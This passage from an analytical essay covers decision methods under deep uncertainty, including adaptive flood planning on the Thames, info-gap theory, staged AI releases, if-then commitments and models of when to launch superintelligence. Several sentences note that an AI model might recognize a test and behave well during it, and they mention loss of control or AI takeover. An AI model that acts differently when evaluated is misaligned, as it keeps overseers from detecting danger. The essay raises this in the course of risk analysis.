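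The search can also expose an assumption that determines the answer. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that this was one of the two that mattered most. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

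There are often too many combinations of assumptions to run them all. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study of carbon taxes in which researchers used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations to represent the rest. In the method's last step, researchers search the full range of possible futures for any that would overturn the recommendation.

The developer in the release example can do a small version of this by hand. Her plan is to wait and test, and she counts it as a failure if its expected value is below 0, which is what she would get by abandoning the technology. If *s* is the test's sensitivity, the plan is worth

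90(1 − *p*) − 1,000(1 − *s*)*p*

With *p* anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the plan can do worse than abandoning only if *p* is above about 8% and the test catches less than 64% of dangers. She therefore doesn't need an exact *p* if she can build a test that catches two-thirds of dangers, because the plan then never does worse than abandoning, whichever expert is right.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

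The Californian plan had one rule for changing course, but in the method called adaptive pathways, planners map out a whole sequence of possible changes. They choose the first steps, list later steps they might need, and pick measurements, called signposts, that show which future is arriving. They also set triggers, the signpost values at which they will move to another step. A trigger must be reached early enough to leave time for that step.

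The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's 2012 plan to protect London from tidal floods. The city depends on river walls and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against very high tides. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports that the sea there could rise by up to 1.15 meters by 2100 in a high-warming scenario. Planners might waste a lot of money by building for that rise now, but they might not have time to build if they waited for certainty.

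According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten. The signposts include sea level, the condition of the defenses, and the number of people and homes at risk. The first full update, in 2023, moved two of the deadlines.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
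| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement in place | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected, so officials kept the date of 2070. But they had to close the barrier more often. Brand and Haigh, who helped develop a tool for projecting closures, put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream would let officials leave the gates open on more tides. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* confirmed that every option for replacing the barrier should stay open until the decision in 2040.

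In August 2026, the agency added a summary of its 15-year review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*, its main page on the plan. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, the Financial Times reported that month that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Unnamed officials said that frequent use had worn the barrier out and interfered with repairs, and they expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. If they are right, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the new deadline for the upstream walls. A decision in 2040 might also leave only ten years to build a replacement. The present barrier began operating about 30 years after the 1953 flood that led to it.

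The plan has worked well so far in one respect, because officials noticed the problem decades before anyone was likely to drown. They also had an unusually helpful signpost, since the sea rises slowly, anyone can measure it, and the closures give warning long before the defenses fail.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, provides a way to measure how robust an option is. A planner starts with a best guess and a requirement, the lowest payoff she would accept. She then works out how wrong her guess could be before an option might fall short. In the release example, with a best guess of 1% and a requirement *r*, the robustness of an option is

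the largest *h* for which [min over *p* within *h* of 1% of the option's expected value] ≥ *r*

and the developer picks the option with the largest *h*. The table gives the highest *p* at which each option still meets three possible requirements.

| Requirement | Release now | Wait and test | Abandon | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 15.3% | any *p* | Abandon |
| 50 | 4.5% | 6.8% | never meets it | Wait |
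| 80 | 1.8% | 1.7% | never meets it | Release |

If her requirement is 50, for example, waiting has a robustness of 5.8 percentage points (6.8 minus 1) and releasing has a robustness of 3.5. The table helps her see how much safety she gives up when she asks for more benefit. But it doesn't show which requirement she should set, and each of these three leads to a different decision.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap decision theory for years and calls it "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that it searches outward from a best guess and stops at the first failure, although under severe uncertainty the guess is likely to be badly wrong. Suppose an engineer must choose a bracket for a machine that could vibrate at anything from 10 to 200 cycles per second, and her best guess is 50. One bracket breaks only between 55 and 57. The other holds between 40 and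 60 and breaks everywhere else. If she followed the theory, she would pick the second because its nearest failure is 10 cycles per second from her guess, compared with 5 for the first, even though the second fails across most of the range.

Sniedovich also showed that the measure is a form of maximin, since it considers the worst case within each distance of the guess. Ben-Haim denies this because his method doesn't consider the worst case over every possibility, which might be unboundedly bad. Defenders add that a best guess is still the best available, and that it helps to know how far off it could safely be. This is reasonable when the guess rests on some evidence. When it doesn't, an option's robustness near the guess is little evidence of how it would do elsewhere, and searching the whole range, as robust decision making does, seems clearly better.

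### Whether "good enough" avoids probabilities

Both methods rely on robust satisficing, in which a person decides what outcome would be good enough and then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose it as a standard of rational choice to replace maximizing expected value when probabilities are too uncertain.

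Robust satisficing appeals to people who think that some decision rules, such as judging options by their worst expected value, depend too much on a few probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set of probabilities to a committee and object that such rules let one or two members overrule the rest.

But to measure how much of the range of probabilities supports an option, someone has to decide how much each part of the range counts. An older rule by the operations researcher Martin Starr, for example, picks the option that is best over the largest share of the range. If the developer spreads her weights evenly from 0.1% to 20%, waiting is best over 67% of the range. If she gives equal weight to equal ratios, so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%, releasing is best over 56% of it. She has no evidence that either weighting is the right one.

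These weights look like probabilities of probabilities, and Savage pointed out that anyone who has those can average them into a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that if no probability in the set is correct, the weights can't be the chances of each being correct, so there is nothing to average. They aren't sure this reply succeeds, partly because the people who use these methods often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply fails when the planner counts possible futures, as she usually does, because exactly one of those will happen.

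The release example avoids part of this problem. With a requirement of 50, waiting is good enough at every *p* where releasing is, and at some others too, so waiting ranks higher whatever the weights. An analyst can look for comparisons like this before arguing about probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad also use an analogy with voting to defend counting the futures where an option is good enough rather than those where it is best. Suppose 60% of voters want a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy and 40% want only a tax. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, the majority may split evenly between them, and the tax-only policy wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so the majority can support both versions. Similarly, counting the futures where a plan is good enough keeps near-identical plans from splitting the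 total between them.

The main defect of choosing the plan that is good enough in the most futures, when the technology is dangerous, is that this rule ignores how badly a plan fails. It is equivalent to maximizing expected value when every future has the same probability and every payoff is either 1 (good enough) or 0 (not). A plan that leads to extinction in 10 of 100 futures would beat one that goes a dollar over budget in 11. The planner could count only extinction as failure, but then she would ignore every other loss. Maximizing expected value accounts for the severity of failures better, if she can assign probabilities honestly.

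Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, suggests that the value of these methods lies in helping people construct the table of options, states and outcomes that decision theorists usually take as given. He describes a study of Boston's reservoirs, in which planners wanted enough water in at least 95% of years. The analysts worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would break that requirement. Climate scientists then needed to estimate only the chance that one of those combinations would occur.

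This seems the best account of what the methods add. Someone who believes in expected value can use all of them to find out which probabilities matter and to think of better options. Helgeson also notes a drawback of such a simple division: "too dry" includes both a slight shortage and a disastrous one.

### A technology that may fail only once

These methods are weaker against a possible catastrophe from a new technology than against a water shortage. If the Californian agency misjudges its supply, its customers pay more and it tries again. A plan that adapts only after a fatal failure is useless, so its signposts have to be early signs of danger, which planners can watch for only if someone knows what they are.

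The simulations are also much less trustworthy. Hydrologists can check their models against long records of rainfall and river flow, but nobody has a tested model of how an advanced AI system might escape human control. Running an untested model thousands of times doesn't help if every run omits the same mechanism. Before the Castle Bravo test, the designers could have varied every number in their forecast and still missed the extra yield from lithium-7. Similarly, in the search above, the developer found that her plan was safe if the test caught 64% of dangers, but she assumed a loss of 1,000. If the loss is 10,000, the same test is good enough only when *p* is below about 2.4%.

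The speed at which forecasts change is another problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) One survey asked experts when machines will outperform people at every task, a more demanding milestone. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The Thames planners update their plan every ten years, so in one year the AI forecast moved by more than a full planning cycle.

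Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should stop arguing about the exact date and prepare for several possible futures, as military planners prepare for wars they think unlikely. They recommend starting with measures useful in all of them, such as expert staff and the ability to test AI systems independently. This is sensible and requires no simulation. But they concede that much of this preparation may come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

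### Staged release and if-then commitments

AI companies already use simple adaptive plans. In a staged release, a developer gives a technology to a few users first and to more people if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. It released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse between releases. OpenAI could have cancelled later releases, but it couldn't have recalled earlier ones because anyone could download the model.

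Whether a staged release helps depends on how much damage a small release can do. Suppose the developer gives her technology to a tenth of its users for a year, and this reveals a danger, if there is one, half the time. If the technology is safe, she gets 91, because only nine-tenths of the benefits arrive late. If it is dangerous and the damage is proportional to the number of users, she loses 100 when the first stage reveals the danger and 1,000 when it doesn't, or 550 on average. If *p* is 5%, the staged release is worth about 59, compared with 45 for releasing to everyone at once. But if a single failure anywhere does the full damage, she loses 1,000 whether or not the first stage reveals the danger, and the staged release is worth about 36.

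In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have specified safeguards in place if its AI reaches a specified capability. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might have to protect the model from theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. The capability test is the signpost, the threshold is the trigger, and the safeguards are the next step.

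The first such commitments were vague and poorly justified. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended them anyway. Nobody can study an AI system that does not exist yet, and risk management in other industries took decades to mature. He thought it was unrealistic to delay AI until its risk management matured, and dangerous to let AI go ahead without restrictions until then. He therefore wanted companies to publish imperfect commitments, notice what goes wrong and revise them, as they would with early versions of software. He suggested that critics worry less about rigor and more about how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

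Some of these commitments have affected how companies release their models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for helping to make weapons, but could no longer rule this out. Applying the safeguards without waiting for proof was a good way to handle a vague trigger.

Companies have also made their commitments weaker or more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which no longer promised to hold back a model whenever the planned safeguards were not ready. A company can therefore do well by Karnofsky's measure, which is how often it revises its policy, even if each revision promises less.

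Karnofsky's comparison with software is also imperfect. Software improves quickly because users complain about its faults, but a safeguard against a rare catastrophe might have a serious fault for years without anyone noticing, so the company would have little feedback to guide revisions. His case is stronger for the parts a company can test safely, such as capability tests, filters and protection against theft. His approach is still better than waiting decades for a mature standard, provided that nobody mistakes an early version for a proven one.

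### An adaptive speed limit

A regulator could also limit how fast a company expands a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this mathematically with one company and one regulator. The company chooses how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. Both sides learn as time passes and as the technology grows, but the company may know more than the regulator. The company is also too eager to expand. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is a rising curve that never bends downward, so the company may get more than its share of the gains or bear less than its share of the harm.

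The regulator works out how far she would scale up the technology in each period if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She forbids the company to go beyond that limit but doesn't penalize it for staying below. She adjusts the limit as evidence comes in.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no system of taxes or limits based on the regulator's information gives society a better worst-case guarantee than this limit. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, she can do no better than choosing the level herself, and the limit achieves the same result. If the company knows more, it may stop short of the limit. But because the company is more eager than society to proceed, any news bad enough to hold it back means that society is better off stopping short too. They also proved that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the limit is the only rule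 that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

"Worst case" here covers everything the company might know and a wide range of what it might want, but not how dangerous the technology might be. To calculate the limit, the regulator still needs a probability of danger and a value for each outcome. A regulator who put that probability at 0.1% could set a far looser limit than one who put it at 20%, and the theorem would apply to both. The theorem is best understood as a result about controlling a company that can't be trusted. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

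### Warnings that come too late or change nothing

The main weakness of all these plans is that a trigger is useless if the warning comes too late or people ignore it. The warning has to come early enough for people to notice it, agree on what it means and act before the damage occurs. On the Thames, it may come decades ahead, but an AI company might have weeks. And while a tide gauge gives the same reading whether or not it is being watched, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, so the warning may not appear at all.

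Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for rethinking policy, such as AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. But they caution against letting these triggers set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They argue that people can't specify thresholds adequately beforehand, and that people dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it.

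They therefore want triggers to prompt a review, not a fixed response. This avoids overreacting to a badly chosen threshold, but it makes underreacting more likely, because a review takes time and can end in a decision to do nothing. The history they describe could equally support agreeing on the response beforehand, at least where the possible harm is irreversible.

In the release example, suppose that a dangerous technology gives some warning 60% of the time, that half of these warnings come early enough, and that managers act on half of those. The plan then stops only 15% of dangers, though the developer may think it stops 60%. If *p* is 5% or 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if the plan stops at least 19% of dangers. With this plan, she would do better to release the technology at once if *p* is 5%, and to abandon it if *p* is 10%. She could make the plan less fragile by requiring a new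 decision before each expansion, so that the technology does not spread further just because nobody reacted to a warning.

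## How long to delay when delay also costs lives

A developer who can delay releasing a technology for one year can also delay it for ten. If the technology could cure diseases, people it might have saved will die during each year of delay, so at some point another year of safety work is no longer worth the additional deaths.

In the release example, she waited to run a test. Safety work during the delay could also make the technology less dangerous. If a year of work halved *p*, waiting would be worth 90 − 545*p*, which is better than releasing at once whenever *p* is above about 1.8%. If the work cut *p* by only a tenth, waiting would be worth 90 − 981*p*, and *p* would have to be above about 8.4%. How long to wait therefore depends on both how large the danger is and how fast it falls.

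### The basic trade-off

In 2021, Damon Binder worked out a simple version of this problem for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarizes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In Binder's version, humanity has a small chance *b* each year of going extinct for reasons other than superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease. A successful launch of superintelligence would end that danger, but the launch itself has a probability *P* of causing extinction. Safety work lowers *P* at a steady rate *k*. The aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving both dangers.

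Delaying the launch a little longer loses *b*(1 − *P*) per year, because humanity might die out before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains *kP* per year, because the launch becomes safer. The two are equal when

*P* = *b* / (*b* + *k*)

and that is the time to launch. Suppose *b* is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts *P* by 10% a year, which makes *k* about 0.105. Humanity should then launch when *P* has fallen to about 0.9%. If *P* starts at 50%, this takes about 38 years. Never launching is always a mistake in this model, since a constant yearly risk of extinction eventually kills everyone.

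### Waiting times for people alive today

Bostrom instead asks how to give the people alive today the longest lives. He leaves out future generations, so the main danger of waiting is that people will die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

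(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years, however. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

When it is possible to wait, the acceptable risk is much lower. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Over a short delay, people die at the rate *m*₀, and each of them loses an expected (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years. In return, the risk of the launch falls at the rate *kP*, which protects 1/*m*₁ years per person, and everyone who survives the delay has also lived through it. The gains and losses are equal when

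*m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ = *kP*/*m*₁ + 1

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch should happen after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. About 21% of the people alive at the start would die during the wait. Even so, waiting would give an average remaining life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once.

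The table gives launch risks from this formula and waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% or less | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
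| 50% | 3.4% or less | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% or less | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are worthwhile only if the danger is large and safety work makes moderate progress. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and if progress is very slow, too many people die during the wait for each small improvement.

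Some of Bostrom's assumptions make waiting look more harmful than it is. His constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die every year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people are fairly young, so most of the deaths are decades away. If the death rate were 1% a year during the wait, the formula would put the launch after about 17 years instead of 9.4, at a risk of about 8%.

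People may also care less about years in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth about 33 years of life today, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now then falls from 97% to about 44%. If safety work cuts a 50% risk by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If it cuts the risk by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

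Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, which shortens the delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. Next, he accounts for most people's unwillingness to risk their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, which raises the delay to 8.4 years. He concludes that such adjustments leave the basic result intact. That is fair when safety work is fast, but when it is slow, the length of the delay depends greatly on the discount rate.

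The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live would be best off waiting about 4 months, until the risk has fallen to 48%. Someone with 60 years left would be best off waiting about 13 years, until it has fallen to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

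### Pausing after the system exists

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can then examine it and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow later, as the easy improvements run out. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% from then on.

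If the system in this scenario starts with a 50% risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to collect the fast gains, and the system launches with a risk of about 26%. If the risk starts at 80%, the best pause lasts 6.3 years. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker also choose the speed of earlier development, it is often best to hurry toward the finished system and pause there, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

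Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, and no finished superintelligence exists to check them against. These scenarios also assume that the world becomes no more dangerous before the launch. Because nearly finished AI might help people make biological weapons or set off a war, Bostrom also considers a death rate that doubles once the system exists. The best pause for a system that starts with an 80% risk then falls from 6.3 years to 2.6. But his calculations in favor of hurrying leave this danger out. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI can do harm while people are still testing it, so hurrying to build a system gives researchers something better to study but may also start the danger sooner.

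A pause may be more useful if the developer can act on what she learns. Bostrom models this with a system whose initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. The developer tests the system each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the current risk. A system with a 90% risk usually fails, but one test barely distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is to launch sooner after passes and keep working after failures.

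In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify an earlier launch. The tests in this model cannot be fooled, but a real system might recognize a test and behave well during it.

Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Computer chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI jumps ahead once it ends. A short pause could also become permanent. He therefore says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

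### Whose lives count

Bostrom's waits are much shorter than Binder's mainly because Bostrom leaves out future generations. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that the future could contain so many people that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But someone who cares about both present and future people has to decide how much weight to give each.

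Even a little concern for future generations allows a much longer delay. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their 910-year life expectancy for future generations could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

In reply to critics, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people count. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible moral outlook, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. This is a good defense of doing the calculation, but it also means the resulting dates aren't his answer to when humanity should launch superintelligence.

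One critic objected that Bostrom's break-even calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. The expected number of life-years is the same, and Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Yet the 97% chance that everyone dies is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it probably leaves no survivors to continue the species.

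Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be worse than letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to the lottery because its outcomes are so unequal. These points about the lottery are reasonable, but the difficulty remains because people's judgments about the two options depend on these differences, and a calculation that counts only life-years cannot represent any of them.

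In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about whether the public would have to consent.

Bostrom expects concern for family members to roughly cancel out, because people who want their children to have long lives have a reason to favor a later launch, and people who want their parents to live have a reason to favor an earlier one. But his argument covers only people alive today, and Häggström says he also cares about people not yet born.

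It is unclear how many people share that concern. One online commenter on Bostrom's paper cited falling birth rates and a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it. In the same research, however, more people did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that many people have some concern for humanity's future but seldom think about it, so it is hard to know how much weight they would give it in such a decision.

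Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a stronger case against delay, arguing that it sacrifices people alive now for uncertain benefits in the far future. He also disputes the usual argument from future generations. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave an empty planet, but AI systems that replaced people could build a civilization, and he doesn't think it would obviously be worth less than ours.

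Nobody knows whether such systems would have lives worth living, so this second argument is speculative. If it is right, future generations provide less reason to delay, and the interests of people alive today matter more. Those people would still die in a takeover, so the argument would not justify launching earlier than is best for them.

### Accepting risk for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers AI that makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society has to decide how long to run it before switching it off. Let *g* be the growth rate with AI, *d* the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of what a person consumes in a year. In a simple version of this model, it is worth running the AI for longer as long as

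*g* > *d* × *v*

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and *v* starts at 6. The AI is worth running at first because 10% is more than the risk multiplied by *v*, which is 6%. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should switch the AI off when *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, the measure of how fast extra money loses its value.

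| Relative risk aversion | Run the AI for | Consumption grows to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times its starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times its starting level | 4.4% |

Economists commonly use both values, yet society would accept more than seven times as much risk under one as under the other. Bostrom notes that Jones also finds the acceptable risk to be much higher if AI reduces mortality, so the case for taking a large risk is much weaker if AI would only make people richer. Since people who are already rich gain the least from more consumption, the best argument for hurrying depends on medical benefits that nobody has yet demonstrated.

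### Danger from time and danger from progress

Companies release a series of increasingly strong systems, but the models so far treat the launch as a single event or the danger as constant. Slowing down also affects two kinds of danger differently. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls them state hazard and step hazard, following a distinction from one of Bostrom's earlier books. State hazard is the danger per month of having a system of a given strength in the world. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows.

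Suppose using the current model carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each month, and moving to the next one carries a 3% risk. A company that moves after six months accepts a total risk of about 6%. If it waits a year, the total is about 9%, because moving is just as dangerous and the company has used the current model for six more months. The longer wait is worthwhile only if the company uses it to reduce the dangers ahead.

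Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also separate risk that builds with time from risk that comes with progress. In earlier work, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might shorten this period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised near-term risk.

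Their distinction usefully corrects the idea that slower is always safer, but it does not show that companies should go faster. Whether they should depends on how much of the danger is state hazard and on what people do with the time gained by delay.

### When a risk ceiling and a deadline conflict

Proposals to slow AI often combine a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe with a limit on how far development may fall behind schedule, usually to keep a rival from catching up. Gan (a different economist from the Gans who modeled AI adoption) asks when a regulator can meet both limits without knowing how productive safety research is.

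In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models stronger and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S* that protects against the current model and every later one:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × *e*^(−*S*)

The hazard halves each time *S* rises by about 0.69. The regulator has to choose a rule that works at every productivity she cannot rule out, so she can promise only what the rule achieves at the lowest of these.

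Gan takes numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It runs from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Under the deadline, every stage of development can arrive up to 12 months late. The ceiling on the hazard is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

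Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would end up about 57 times the ceiling, so the company would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the productivity Gan uses as his reference, each halving takes about 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The work therefore takes at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as this, the company could not keep both promises under any rule.

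That calculation leaves no computing power for building stronger models. Gan therefore proposes a plan that does both, called learn-then-replay:

1. For 12 months the company stops making its models stronger and puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. It then follows its original development schedule, exactly one year late.

The plan works because computing power doubles every six months in this scenario. The original schedule used half of the company's computing power to make models stronger. A year later the company has four times as much computing power, so the same work takes an eighth of it. The company can use the other seven-eighths for safety research while it follows the delayed schedule.

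This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's reference value. If it is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive, another plan might keep both, but Gan does not know of one.

The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at the lowest productivity that allows it to work, compared with 75% at full speed with the reference productivity. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the services' value over five years because almost all of that value comes later. Other versions of the plan leave some computing power for customers.

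| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at the reference productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

A regulator who can rule out low productivity in safety research can therefore choose a plan with far fewer deaths from delay. But if the research is less productive than she thought, that plan will exceed the ceiling.

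Gan counts lost services but not deaths from disease during the delay. Including those deaths would not change the conclusion in this scenario. Even if 2.5% of people died during a year of waiting, as Bostrom assumes, that is far less than the fall in risk from 75% to 8% over the same year, so both approaches favor a delay.

### When in development to pause

Learning first works well in Gan's scenario because early research makes every later model safer. At the start, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all the hazard still ahead, while the current model adds very little. By month 16, another month with the current model adds more hazard than a month of research removes, because that model is already dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

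A later pause can be better if researchers learn more from stronger models, as Bostrom expects. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to about month 9. Waiting until then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. The improvement is small, and a company that planned to pause later would have to be confident that it would still do so.

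A pause can reduce risk without producing any safety knowledge. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the company would have more computing power afterward and would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. Permanently reducing the share of computing power for development would, in Gan's example, raise the risk by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because each dangerous model would stay at the frontier for longer.

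The benefit from catching up depends on an advance being equally dangerous at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, rapid progress after a pause could make things worse. That seems quite plausible, since people have less time to notice problems when models improve quickly. A pause that produces no safety knowledge is therefore hard to justify by the catch-up argument alone.

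### Judgments behind the numbers

The 75% risk and the 18 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and Gan's reference productivity also rests on judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessments and legal limits would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for such a pause to reduce risk that much. A regulator cannot look up whether the true productivity meets the required minimum of 0.69 times this reference value.

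Other people put the risk much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If full-speed development carried a 10% risk and the ceiling and productivity stayed the same, the company would need at least about 6 months of safety research instead of 17. When Gan tries smaller risks, he lowers the ceiling too, so the required productivity does not change. This shows his method is consistent, but it does not make the original figures more certain.

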